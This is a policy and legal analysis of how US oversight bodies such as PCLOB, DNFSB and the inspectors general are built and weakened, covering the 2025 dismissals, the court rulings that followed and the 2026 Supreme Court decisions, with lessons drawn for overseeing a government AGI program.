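# The fragility of independent oversight boards in US national security, and what it means for overseeing an AGI program

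## What the boards are and what makes them independent

Several US bodies oversee government work that is secret, dangerous or both. They are part of the executive branch, which the president runs, and have access to classified material that outsiders rarely see. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews counterterrorism programs, especially surveillance. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) reviews safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. Inspectors general audit and investigate the departments they work in, and report to both the department head and Congress.

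A government program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across all mental work, would need oversight for the same reasons. Much of it would presumably be classified, as surveillance is, and a serious mistake could harm people far outside the program, as a plutonium accident could. Anyone designing a board for such a program would probably start from the existing ones, so it matters how those boards work and how they fail.

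All of these bodies belong to the branch of government they examine, so their independence is a matter of degree. It depends on the rules about who picks the members, how long they serve, who can dismiss them, who funds them, and what they may see.

### PCLOB: from White House board to separate agency

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) grew out of the 9/11 Commission, which Congress and President George W. Bush set up to investigate the attacks of September 11, 2001. In its July 2004 report, the commission found that the public had given the government enormous authority to fight terrorism, and it recommended a board within the executive branch to oversee the government's commitment to defend civil liberties. Bush created a President's Board on Safeguarding Americans' Civil Liberties that year, according to PCLOB's *History and Mission*. That board stopped meeting after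 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created PCLOB.

This first PCLOB had little independence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reviewed its design in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). Congress placed the board in the Executive Office of the President, the president's staff organization, and had it work "under the general supervision of the President." The Senate confirmed only the chair and vice chair, while the president chose the other three members alone. All five served "at the pleasure of the President," so the president could dismiss them for any reason or none (at-will removal). The intelligence director and the Attorney General could each withhold information from the board on broad security grounds.

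The arrangement failed with the board's first annual report to Congress, which White House staff edited without telling the members beforehand. The Bush administration made more than 200 revisions, the *Washington Post* found at the time, and cut a passage on anti-terrorism programs that intelligence officials themselves had thought potentially problematic. One member, Lanny Davis, resigned over the edits and told a House subcommittee in July 2007 that "it simply was not possible to have independent oversight" while the White House treated the members as its own staff. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, a report for Congress (Hatch 2012), records that other critics saw the board as a "presidential appendage."

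The following month, Congress passed the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act of 2007, which moved PCLOB out of the White House and made it a separate agency within the executive branch. The act removed the supervision and "pleasure of the President" clauses, gave members six-year terms, and made all five subject to Senate confirmation. Under the current law, as amended since 2007, the chair works full time and no more than three members may belong to one party. The president must also consult the other party's leaders in Congress before appointing anyone from outside the president's own party.

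However, Congress did not add a for-cause protection, a rule that a member may be dismissed only for stated faults such as neglect of duty. The 2007 text neither allows nor forbids the president to dismiss members at will. This gap matters because courts presume that a president who appoints an official may also dismiss that official, unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise, either in plain words or through the structure and function of the office. There are arguments for and against reading a protection into the text. Congress deleted an at-will clause two months after the edited report had become a scandal, and it is hard to see why it would have done so if it wanted the president to keep that power. But Congress also left out the stock phrase it had used to protect members of other agencies. After the White House dismissed three members in January 2025, the gap became the central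 issue in a lawsuit. As late as November 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still urging a ruling in the board's favor.

The usual reason for keeping the board in the executive branch, even after the experience of 2007, is access. Eleven Members of Congress (2025) argued in a brief for that lawsuit that PCLOB can see intelligence material that is formally or practically out of reach for most of Congress, and that it has time, which the intelligence committees mostly lack, for deep reviews of single programs. They also argued that its reports are useful to legislators only if the president cannot dismiss members for what they write. On this argument, the board needs to be inside the executive branch to get access but independent of the president for its reports to be useful. The brief comes from politicians who want the board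 protected, but the tension is real, and an AGI board would face it too.

PCLOB's powers are to review, advise and report. It reviews proposed and existing counterterrorism laws, policies and practices, and advises the president and the agencies on them. At least twice a year it reports to Congress and the president, in unclassified form as far as possible. Those reports must include any dissenting views from members and list the proposals that the government carried out against the board's advice. Members must testify when Congress asks.

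The board may obtain any executive branch record relevant to its work, including classified ones, and may interview any federal employee. If an agency unreasonably refuses, the board complains to the head of that same agency, who must then ensure that the board gets what it needs. The board cannot issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce evidence. To subpoena a company or a private person, a majority of members must ask the Attorney General, who has 30 days to either issue the subpoena or explain in writing why not. In 2015 Congress barred the board from examining covert action, meaning operations abroad that the government does not acknowledge.

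### DNFSB: advice that the energy secretary must answer

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988. According to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the government put nuclear weapons production ahead of safety at its weapons plants for most of the Cold War. After the accidents at two civilian reactors, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, lawmakers began to doubt that the Energy Department could police its own weapons complex. The report adds that, by creating the board, Congress may have been implicitly conceding that internal overseers might trade safety against the program's goals. The board covers about 100 facilities at 10 sites with a staff of about 110. Some of the staff work as resident inspectors at five of the sites and file weekly reports, which the board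 publishes.

The president appoints DNFSB's five members and the Senate confirms them, again with no more than three from one party. Congress set stricter expertise requirements than it did for PCLOB. Members must be respected experts in nuclear safety and may not have any significant financial relationship with the Energy Department or its contractors. They serve five-year terms, with a second term allowed only under certain conditions and never a third. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people for the president to draw on. According to the U.S. Code, Congress has changed these membership rules repeatedly since 2013 without adding a clause on dismissing members, so DNFSB has the same gap as PCLOB. Its members probably have a weaker argument for implied protection from dismissal, because Congress never deleted an at-will clause from DNFSB's statute as it did from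 PCLOB's.

The board's main instrument is the formal recommendation, which is only advice but follows an unusually elaborate procedure set by statute (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2023). The board first sends a draft to the energy secretary, who has 30 days to comment. It then issues the final version and, unless it is classified, publishes it for public comment. Within 45 days of publication, or up to 90 if the board agrees, the secretary must accept or reject the recommendation in writing. After a rejection, the board either reaffirms or revises its recommendation, and the secretary has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons and send them to six committees of Congress. If the secretary accepts, the department must give the board a plan within a further 90 days and should carry it out within a year, or tell Congress why it has not. If the board sees an "imminent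 or severe threat" to public health and safety, the decision goes to the president.

The board's January 2024 recommendation, for example, concerned how Los Alamos National Laboratory moves radioactive material around its site. The board found that the laboratory had not analyzed certain accidents, such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff, and recommended better safety controls at the site and stronger department rules for on-site transport.

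The board cannot compel the secretary to do anything at any point in this procedure. Its task is to inform the secretary, whom the statute describes as both "operator and regulator" of the weapons sites. Congress also specified that nothing the board does or fails to do may delay the construction of a new facility, and it excluded the safety of the weapons themselves from the board's functions. But the secretary cannot quietly ignore a recommendation, because a rejection must be signed, explained and, where classification allows, made public.

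DNFSB has stronger powers to gather information than PCLOB. It issues its own subpoenas and can impose binding reporting requirements on the secretary of energy. The department must give it "prompt and unfettered access" to sites, staff and information, and the secretary may refuse information only to a person who lacks a clearance or has no need for it. If the secretary denies a written request, the board and the secretary must both report the refusal to Congress in their half-yearly reports. PCLOB's statute does not require both sides to report refusals, so a refusal can stay between PCLOB and the agency.

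### Inspectors general: investigators inside the department

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978 to improve oversight within departments. During the floor debate, Senator Thomas Eagleton called independence an inspector general's "most important" characteristic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025). An inspector general is a single official, so the position can't be balanced between parties. The president appoints one for each major department and the Senate confirms the choice. Both are supposed to disregard party and consider only integrity and professional ability. Inspectors general have no fixed term.

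Under the U.S. Code, an inspector general works under the general supervision of the department's head, but the head may not stop an audit, an investigation or a subpoena. Inspectors general may see all of the department's records that bear on its programs. They can subpoena documents from contractors and other outsiders and have a court enforce the order, but the Code bars them from subpoenaing federal agencies. They send their recommendations to the department's head and the relevant committees of Congress, and the Code requires them to post the recommendations online within three days, leaving out whatever the law keeps secret.

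The act makes an exception for the departments that do the most secret work, and this may be its most relevant clause for an AGI program. The defense secretary may bar the Pentagon's inspector general from beginning or finishing an investigation, seeing information or issuing a subpoena when the subject is intelligence, sensitive operational plans or anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The only requirements are that the inspector general notify Congress within 30 days and that the secretary give reasons within 30 days after that. The U.S. Code gives the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security similar powers over their departments' inspectors general. If one of these departments ran a secret AGI program, the department's head could block an investigation of the program, which the inspector general has no power to halt.

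Congress wrote rules for removing inspectors general but not for removing members of the two boards. The president may remove an inspector general, but since 2008 has had to notify both houses of Congress 30 days beforehand. Since 2022 the notice has also had to contain a "substantive rationale" with detailed reasons specific to the case. The act does not appear to limit the grounds for removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General*. In 2024 President Biden gave notice that he would remove the inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board. The notice rule gave Senator Chuck Grassley time to object that the explanation was inadequate, but no way to stop the removal.

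For a long time, custom protected inspectors general more than the statute did. Ronald Reagan removed all 15 on the day he took office in 1981, then renominated five after members of both parties protested. L. H. Fountain, who chaired the responsible House committee, was less concerned about the disruption to the offices than about the impression that inspectors general were political appointees who leave with each administration. Later presidents removed individual inspectors general, but none removed them as a group at a change of administration until January 2025.

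### The three compared

None of these bodies can order a program to stop. They can investigate and report what they find to people who can, chiefly Congress, the department's head and the president. Their protections are all meant to preserve those two abilities, and the table lists the main protections under current statutes.

| | PCLOB | DNFSB | Inspectors general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Six years, renewable | Five years, two terms at most | No fixed term |
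| Quorum (members needed for formal action) | Three of five | Three of five; without them the chair may act for up to a year, under conditions | Not applicable: one official |
| Holdover (staying on after the term ends) | Up to one year, if the member wishes and no successor has arrived | Only if the member's departure would cost the board its quorum | Not applicable; when the post falls vacant, the first assistant normally acts |
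| Removal rule | No clause | No clause | President may remove after 30 days' notice to Congress, with detailed reasons |
| Source of money | Appropriations from Congress, with open-ended authorization | Appropriations from Congress, which must also renew the authorization every year | Appropriations from Congress; the president's budget must show the inspector general's own estimate separately |
| Right to information | Relevant executive-branch records, except on covert action; subpoenas only through the Attorney General | "Prompt and unfettered access," subject to clearance and need; own subpoenas | All relevant department records; own subpoenas, but not against federal agencies; some department heads may block access on security grounds |

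The removal row is surprising because these are among the government's best-known independent watchdogs, yet Congress gave none of them express for-cause protection. Congress was much more generous with access to information, giving all three broad rights with exceptions for the most sensitive subjects.

### Five ways to weaken a board

A government that finds a board inconvenient can weaken it in five ways that are easier than abolishing it, which would take an act of Congress. Each works through one or more of the provisions above, and a government can use several at once.

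1. The president dismisses members. This is the fastest method, and with no removal clause in either board's statute the members have to go to court to find out whether it was lawful. It also works on the members who remain, who now know what a critical report might cost them.

2. Seats stay empty. Nobody has to do anything for this to happen, since terms run out by themselves. With five seats and a quorum of three, three vacancies are enough to stop formal action. Congress tried to guard against this at DNFSB by giving the president 180 days after a term ends to nominate someone. But the president can meet the deadline by sending the Senate Armed Services Committee a report on why there is no nominee, and can go on sending reports every 90 days.

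3. Money does not arrive. The president can request too little, Congress can appropriate too little, or the White House budget office can be slow with apportionment, the step that releases money Congress has already appropriated. An inspector general may tell Congress, in the budget itself, that the president's request would substantially inhibit the work. DNFSB has to send Congress a letter each year certifying that the request is sufficient, and the statute does not provide for a letter certifying the opposite.

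4. Agencies withhold information. An outright refusal leaves a trace, at least at DNFSB, where both sides must report it. Delay is harder to pin down, because an agency that has promised an answer for next month has not refused anything.

5. Only one side's members remain. The party rule at both boards is a ceiling of three members from one party, and neither statute requires that anyone from another party serve at all. Congress evidently foresaw the possibility: DNFSB may hold a closed discussion only if a member of each party attends, "unless all members of the Board are of the same political party." A board that keeps only the president's party can have at most three members, which is exactly a quorum, so it can still vote and publish. PCLOB's reports would still have to include minority views, but there might be no minority left to write them.

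## The 2025 removals and the lawsuits over them

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on January 20, 2025. By the end of the fifth day, the Department of Homeland Security had ended every membership of the Cyber Safety Review Board, and the White House had dismissed three of PCLOB's four members and about 17 inspectors general. The law protected these officials to different degrees. The cyber board had no statute and existed only because an earlier president had ordered it. PCLOB has a statute, but the statute has no rule on dismissal. The inspectors general had an explicit rule on dismissal, which Congress had tightened two years before. The PCLOB members and the inspectors general sued, and in both cases a judge found that the president had broken the law. By early December 2026, neither lawsuit had returned anyone to office for more than a few weeks.

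### A board with no statute behind it

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, in Executive Order 14028. The board was meant to investigate major hacks and recommend changes, roughly as accident investigators do after plane crashes. Its members were senior federal officials and experts from private companies. In its best-known report, from 2024, the board found that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into the email accounts of senior US officials. When the administration changed, the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into US telephone companies.

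Acting homeland security secretary Benjamine Huffman ended this work in a memo dated January 20, 2025, which terminated all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including the cyber board, with immediate effect. He said he was doing this to stop the misuse of resources and put national security first, and he invited the outgoing members to reapply.

The administration had a very strong legal position. One president had created the board by executive order, so the next president's department could remove its members. Congress had set no terms or removal rules for them, so they had little basis for a lawsuit. An AGI board created by executive order would be equally vulnerable, however good its members and its access were.

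### How PCLOB lost three members

On January 21, Trent Morse, the deputy director of the White House personnel office, emailed PCLOB's three Democratic members. The emails asked each of them to resign by the close of business on January 23 and warned that otherwise their positions would end, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, which later heard the case. The emails gave no reason. The three members were the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, and two part-time members, the lawyer Travis LeBlanc and the computer scientist Edward Felten. Trump had first nominated LeBlanc and Felten in 2018, and the Senate had confirmed each of them twice.

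LeBlanc and Felten did not resign and kept working until Monday, January 27. That day, by their account, Beth Williams, the board's only Republican, told the staff to cut off the two men's email and office access and take them off the website. The government objected that this was hearsay but did not otherwise dispute it, and the court treated it as fact. A second email from Morse then confirmed that their positions had ended the previous Thursday at 17:01. Both men asked for a copy of the president's official decision. Morse replied to LeBlanc, "This email serves as the Presidential action."

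The dismissals left Williams as the only member of a board that needs three to take formal action. They also interrupted a report on facial recognition at airports and another on Section 702, the law that lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies. Congress had to decide by April 2026 whether to renew Section 702, and the board had planned its report for that debate.

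In Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board* (2025), an interview from shortly before the lawsuit, LeBlanc said the three appeared to have lost their posts solely because they were Democrats. LeBlanc thought the administration could easily go on to dismiss a future member over a draft opinion it disliked. The interview also shows how the removals harm the government itself. Companies move Europeans' personal data to the United States under an agreement with the European Union, and American negotiators had cited PCLOB as a central part of the oversight protecting that data. LeBlanc argued that this assurance is much weaker if every member serves at the president's pleasure. LeBlanc had an obvious stake in the matter, but a government that wants outsiders to trust a secret program does gain from having a reviewer it cannot simply dismiss.

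### Walton's ruling: protection by design

LeBlanc and Felten filed suit on February 24. Franklin, whose extended term would have ended on January 29 anyway, did not join them. Their complaint, as quoted in the case docket, alleged that the "sole purpose and sole result" of the dismissals would be to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public from learning how the administration treats civil liberties. The government argued that it did not need cause to dismiss them and never claimed to have any.

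Judge Reggie Walton had to decide first whether the statute restricted dismissal, then whether the Constitution allowed such a restriction, and finally whether a court could do anything about the dismissals if they were unlawful.

Walton accepted in his opinion of May 21, 2025 that the statute does not expressly protect members from removal, but found that the board's structure and function made such protection clear. The main evidence was that Congress rewrote the statute in 2007, after the White House had edited the board's first report. Congress deleted the clause under which members served at the president's pleasure, and required the president to choose them for their expertise in civil liberties and "without regard to political affiliation."

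Congress also changed the board's purpose. The 2004 board advised the president and the agencies and made sure they considered privacy when carrying out their policies. Since 2007 the board has also advised Congress and reviewed the executive branch's actions against terrorism. Walton noted that courts have used its reports too. One appeals court relied on a PCLOB report for much of its description of Section 702 surveillance because many of the program's procedures are classified. It would be odd for Congress to create a body to report on the president's programs and let the president freely dismiss the people who write the reports.

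The members' constitutional argument relied on an exception to the president's removal power that the Supreme Court made in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*. It allowed Congress to protect members of expert, multi-member agencies from removal if the agencies do not wield substantial executive power, meaning the power to carry out the law. PCLOB can only review, advise and report, so it seemed to fit that description better than most agencies. Walton held that the restriction on removing its members was constitutional as applied to the two men.

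The government also argued that a court could not reinstate LeBlanc and Felten even if their removals were unlawful, but Walton disagreed. The order issued with his opinion declared the dismissals "null and void." It declared LeBlanc a member until January 29, 2028, and Felten, whose second term had already ended, a member until a successor took office or the one-year holdover ran out on January 29, 2026. Until their service ended, the president could dismiss either man only for cause. The order also barred the board, its executive director, Williams and Morse from treating the two as removed. It did not bar the president, who was also a defendant. Judges are reluctant to give a president direct orders, and an order to the people who control email accounts and office access can have the same practical effect.

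Reinstatement was also the only remedy of much use to them. Dismissed officials can often claim lost wages, but both men told the court that they had no back pay to claim because they earned more from their other work than the board's part-time pay. Such outside earnings are probably common among the experts a part-time board would want, so a government that dismisses them unlawfully may owe them nothing.

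### The appeals court's stay: silence means no protection

The government asked Walton to suspend the order during its appeal. Walton refused within a day, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit) granted the request on July 1, 2025, after the order had been in effect for 41 days.

Such a suspension, called a stay, is not a final ruling. Before granting one, judges consider whether the side requesting it will probably win, whether that side would suffer irreparable harm without it, how it would affect the other side, and what the public interest requires. The three judges, all Trump appointees, sided with the government on all four questions.

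The judges reasoned that PCLOB's members are principal officers, the highest class of appointed officials, because they report only to the president. The president can generally remove such officers at will. In the judges' view, Congress can restrict that power only for a narrow group of agencies, and only with "very clear and explicit language," which PCLOB's statute lacks. They took that phrase from a Supreme Court decision issued four days before their ruling, so Walton could not have considered it.

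The judges accepted that the Supreme Court has occasionally inferred protection from removal when a statute does not mention it, but they held that it has done so only for bodies that judge cases. The standard example is the War Claims Commission, which ruled on individual compensation claims and, like a court, needed complete freedom from the president to do so. The judges concluded that PCLOB's members have no implied protection because the board analyzes and advises rather than deciding cases.

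Walton and the appeals judges therefore agreed that Congress has to be clear if it wants to restrict removal. Walton thought a board's whole design could make that clear, while the appeals judges thought that, without explicit words, only one kind of work by the board could. The government also argued in its August 2025 brief that it was "particularly implausible" that Congress would have rewritten so much of the statute in 2007 and created a restriction on dismissal without clear words, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025).

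The government probably has the better argument on precedent. The D.C. Circuit had already refused in 2023 to find implied removal protection for the Administrative Conference, which advises agencies on their procedures. Congress knows how to write a removal clause, and requiring it to do so keeps judges from guessing whether it intended protection. The result still seems strange, because judges are protected so that they can rule against the president, and a watchdog that may have to report against the president needs much the same freedom. Under the appeals court's rule, a body that awards compensation gets implied protection, but one that examines the president's own surveillance programs does not.

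The stay is less persuasive on the balance of harms. The judges followed *Trump v. Wilcox*, in which the Supreme Court, one day after Walton's ruling, had allowed the president to keep dismissed members of two other boards out of office while they sued. One of those boards hears labor disputes and the other hears appeals from federal employees. The Supreme Court reasoned that the government risks more when a dismissed officer continues "exercising the executive power" than the officer risks by staying out. The appeals judges saw no reason why the balance should be different for PCLOB, but an obvious reason is that PCLOB exercises hardly any executive power. If Felten and LeBlanc had stayed for another year, they could have done little to the government beyond writing reports.

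LeBlanc and Felten argued that without them the board would lack a quorum and could not do its statutory work. The judges replied that the officials in *Wilcox* had made a similar argument and lost. They wrote that the public interest lies in the link between voters and the president they elect, and that an injunction that wrongly protects officials from the president's supervision breaks that link. This is the most serious part of the administration's case. Voters can punish a president for bad surveillance policy, but they cannot punish a board member whom nobody can dismiss. The argument is strong for officials whose decisions bind people. It seems weaker for a board that only advises, since voters can hold a president to account for a secret program only if somebody tells them about it.

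### The appeal since then

The two men asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the stay, and it refused on July 18, 2025. Twenty states and the Arizona legislature filed a brief for the government in August. In September, members of Congress filed a brief supporting the board. *Wyden Leads 11 Members of Congress Urging Appeals Court to Uphold Independence* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2025) quotes the brief's warning that a president with at-will removal could dismiss members until the board fell below its quorum. The removals had already left the board without a quorum by then.

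The court had planned to hear the appeal in late October, but on October 1 it took the case off the calendar until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute over the dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported. Waiting made sense because *Slaughter* would determine how much of the *Humphrey's Executor* exception survived. But the stay remained in force during the delay, so the dismissed members lost time in office while the government lost nothing.

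Walton's order could have kept Felten on the board until January 29, 2026, at the latest. That date passed while the case was on hold, and no ruling can now restore the months he lost. The April 2026 deadline for Section 702 also passed before the appeals court had heard the case.

The Supreme Court decided *Slaughter* in the president's favor in June 2026. The next day it declined to hear the case of a dismissed member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. In October it also declined to hear the case of Gwynne Wilcox, the dismissed labor board member named in *Trump v. Wilcox*, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter*. The temporary exclusion of these two officials, which the appeals judges had used as their model for PCLOB, thus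 became permanent.

A new panel of Judges Henderson, Pillard and Edwards heard argument in PCLOB's case on November 17, 2026, according to the D.C. Circuit's list of recorded hearings. The panel heard a dispute over the United States Institute of Peace the same day, and Birle (2026), in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, reported that day on arguments over removals from "two obscure government boards." The new panel can disagree with the stay, which only predicted who would win. It had not ruled by early December.

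LeBlanc's position is still difficult, because winning requires showing both that Congress implied protection from removal and that such protection is constitutional after *Slaughter*. Even a victory would come at least 22 months after the dismissals, with little more than a year left of a term that ends in January 2028, and the government could ask for another stay. A victory also would not restore the quorum by itself. The dismissals left the board with one member, and LeBlanc's return would make two unless the president appointed others. Congress wrote six-year terms so that members would outlast a president, but a president who dismisses them at the start of a four-year term can keep them out for most of it by litigating.

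### Inspectors general: a clear rule, clearly broken

The inspectors general had a stronger legal claim than the PCLOB members because Congress had explicitly specified what the president must do before removing an inspector general. Congress had tightened those requirements as presidents found ways around them.

In April 2020, President Trump gave Congress the required 30 days' notice that he was removing Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, who had told Congress about the whistleblower complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump told Congress only that he no longer had full confidence in Atkinson, and the White House put Atkinson on leave at once, so the notice period had no practical effect. In May, Steve Linick, the State Department's inspector general, was removed in much the same way. Congress responded with the stricter rule of 2022, which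 also restricted the use of leave during the notice period.

On the evening of Friday, January 24, 2025, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general, effective immediately, in two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities." Congress received no advance notice and no individual reasons for the removals. Those dismissed included the inspectors general of the Defense and State Departments, two of the people best placed to examine secret programs. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* reports that the White House publicly described those removed as "rogue, partisan bureaucrats who have weaponized the justice system against their political enemies." This explanation differs from the one in the emails and is not specific to any individual.

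Eight of them sued. The government's lawyers argued that the limits on removal conflict with the president's constitutional power to dismiss executive officials. The notice rule only requires the president to wait a month and explain the removal in writing, so the argument implies that Congress cannot require even that.

On September 24, 2025, eight months after the dismissals, Judge Ana Reyes, a Biden appointee, ruled that the president had broken the law but refused to reinstate the inspectors general. Reyes called the violation "obvious" and wrote that the inspectors general "deserved better from their government." An injunction, however, requires irreparable harm, which is harm that a later judgment could not repair. If the court reinstated the inspectors general, the president could send Congress the notice and the reasons and lawfully remove them 30 days later. Their "inability to perform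 their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm," Reyes wrote, in a passage quoted by Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025).

Reyes left the constitutional argument undecided, and postponed the inspectors' claim for back pay because *Slaughter* was still pending. Mark Greenblatt, the dismissed inspector general of the Interior Department, had not joined the lawsuit, but he welcomed the finding that the dismissals were illegal and hoped it would lead to better protections.

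The ruling's logic is hard to fault, but it weakens the case for relying on notice rules. A procedural rule protects an official only for as long as the procedure takes, which here was 30 days. The court took eight months to rule. When a court takes longer than the procedure would have, the government can break the rule with little consequence.

Judge Reyes considered the harm to the inspectors general, but Congress wrote the notice rule for its own benefit. The rule was meant to give it time to object and to find out whether a president was removing someone in the middle of an awkward investigation. Senators Chuck Grassley and Richard Durbin, the leading Republican and Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, wrote to the president within days to ask for the missing reasons. Two senators could do little more by themselves. Congress as a whole can do more, such as withhold money or refuse to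 confirm successors, but its members would have to be willing to act against a president whose party controlled both chambers in 2025.

The loss of oversight did not decide the outcome of either lawsuit. The appeals judges in PCLOB's case acknowledged the missing quorum but did not base their decision on it. Reyes considered the harm to eight officials, who had distinguished careers and would find other work. The greatest harm from an unlawful dismissal is probably the loss of investigations that a watchdog would have carried out had its posts not been vacant. That harm is also the hardest to present to a court, because nobody knows what those investigations would have found.

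Meanwhile the president filled the posts. By late September 2025 the Senate had confirmed Peter Thomson as inspector general of the CIA and Cheryl Mason as inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Government Executive. Democrats objected to the choice of Mason, who had been a senior adviser to the secretary of the department she would now investigate. They could cite the statute's requirement that presidents choose inspectors general without regard to party, but it gave them no way to block the appointment.

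The president also replaced the acting heads of three inspector general offices, which the law permits if the replacement already works in an inspector general's office. One of the three, René Rocque of the Education Department, had notified Congress that officials there were stonewalling an investigation into the effects of staff cuts. *Government Executive* did not report that the warning was the reason for the change. But acting officials filled many of the posts left vacant by the January dismissals, and they now had reason to wonder whether sending Congress a similar warning would put their own positions at risk.

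## What the Supreme Court's 2026 rulings let Congress protect

The appeals judges who kept LeBlanc and Felten off PCLOB relied mainly on the lack of a for-cause clause in the board's statute. Congress could add one, but whether it would survive in court depends on two Supreme Court decisions of June 29, 2026. The justices struck down the for-cause clause for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, but upheld a similar clause for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Neither case was about a watchdog, so the implications for PCLOB, DNFSB and the inspectors general have to be inferred from the justices' reasoning.

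### From a single president to dismissal at will

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two remaining Democrats. The statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Trump alleged none of these and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, but the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

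Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the Constitution's text, which gives "the executive Power" to one president, who must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed." The drafters chose one person over a council so that voters would know whom to blame, and Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility." But one person can't carry out every law alone, so the president needs officers, who use the president's power rather than their own. If the president could not dismiss them, they could use that power against the president's wishes, and voters would again not know whom to blame. Roberts concluded that the president must be able to dismiss them at will.

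The Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, so Roberts also relied on early practice. In 1789 the First Congress debated who could dismiss the head of the new Department of Foreign Affairs. The House replaced a clause saying that the president could with one that assumed he already had the power, because the original might have suggested that Congress was granting it. The Court relied on that episode in *Myers v. United States* (1926), when it held that the president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent.

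The obstacle was *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect members of some expert agencies from dismissal. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without citing any of the causes for removal in the statute. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for back pay. The justices ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. They accepted that a president may freely dismiss "purely executive" officers, but held that the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power." They said the FTC helped the courts by recommending remedies in antitrust cases and helped Congress by investigating and reporting. They regarded its work in bringing charges of unfair competition as partly legislative and partly judicial.

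Roberts called this view of the FTC "almost fictional" and argued that later decisions had made it untenable. The Court held in 1976 that suing to enforce the law is an executive task, and in 1983 that writing binding rules under a statute is one too. In 1988 it acknowledged that even the FTC of 1935 had exercised some executive power by modern standards. Today's FTC writes rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies for penalties that can reach billions of dollars, so Roberts did not think the case was close.

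He also found no good reason to keep *Humphrey's* as a precedent. Judges disagreed about which agencies it covered. Congress had relied on it to create agencies, but in his view long use cannot give Congress a power that belongs to the president. He kept only the observation that an agency with no executive power may fall outside the rule. "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*," he wrote, "we overrule it." A protected oversight board would have to rely on that observation.

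Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the Constitution leaves the matter to Congress and the president. She argued that the 1789 debate settled only whether the president needed the Senate's consent to dismiss an officer, and that no version of the bill would have stopped Congress from limiting the grounds for dismissal. Hamilton wanted a single executive but still expected the Senate to have a say in removals. Since 1887, when Congress created a commission to regulate the railroads, presidents across the political spectrum had signed laws protecting members of such agencies.

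Sotomayor also explained why the other safeguards depend on protection from dismissal. Without it, a president can evade a party-balance rule by dismissing everyone from the other party, and can cut a long term short at any time. Her example was the FTC, which the 2025 dismissals had left with two Republicans and no Democrats. PCLOB is an equally good example.

Sotomayor probably has the better historical argument. She cited scholars who broadly support Roberts's view of presidential power but still conclude that the 1789 vote left Congress free to limit removals. Roberts's point about accountability is harder to answer, at least for an agency like the FTC. A company facing a billion-dollar penalty can fairly complain if no elected official can be blamed for it. That complaint doesn't apply to an advisory board, which imposes no penalties.

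### Why the Federal Reserve is different

In August 2025 Trump announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause." A district judge ordered that Cook stay in office while she sued. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave that order in place. Roberts wrote this opinion too, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three *Slaughter* dissenters.

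Roberts justified the different result with history. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second Bank in 1816. Private shareholders chose all of the First Bank's directors and 20 of the Second Bank's 25. Roberts took this as evidence that the founding generation wanted to keep politicians away from monetary policy. In his view the Federal Reserve continues that tradition, so Congress may protect its governors.

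The distinction is hard to defend. "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" asked Justice Amy Coney Barrett, one of the four dissenters. According to Just Security's *The Federal Reserve Exception to the Slaughter Rule*, the early banks were private companies with no governmental authority, while the Federal Reserve's board is a public regulator. By that account, the board's closest early counterpart is the Treasury secretary, who had limited powers to check on the First Bank and whom the president could remove at will. Kavanaugh's separate opinion suggests a more practical motive, since he warned that even brief uncertainty about the central bank's status could cause turmoil in the world economy.

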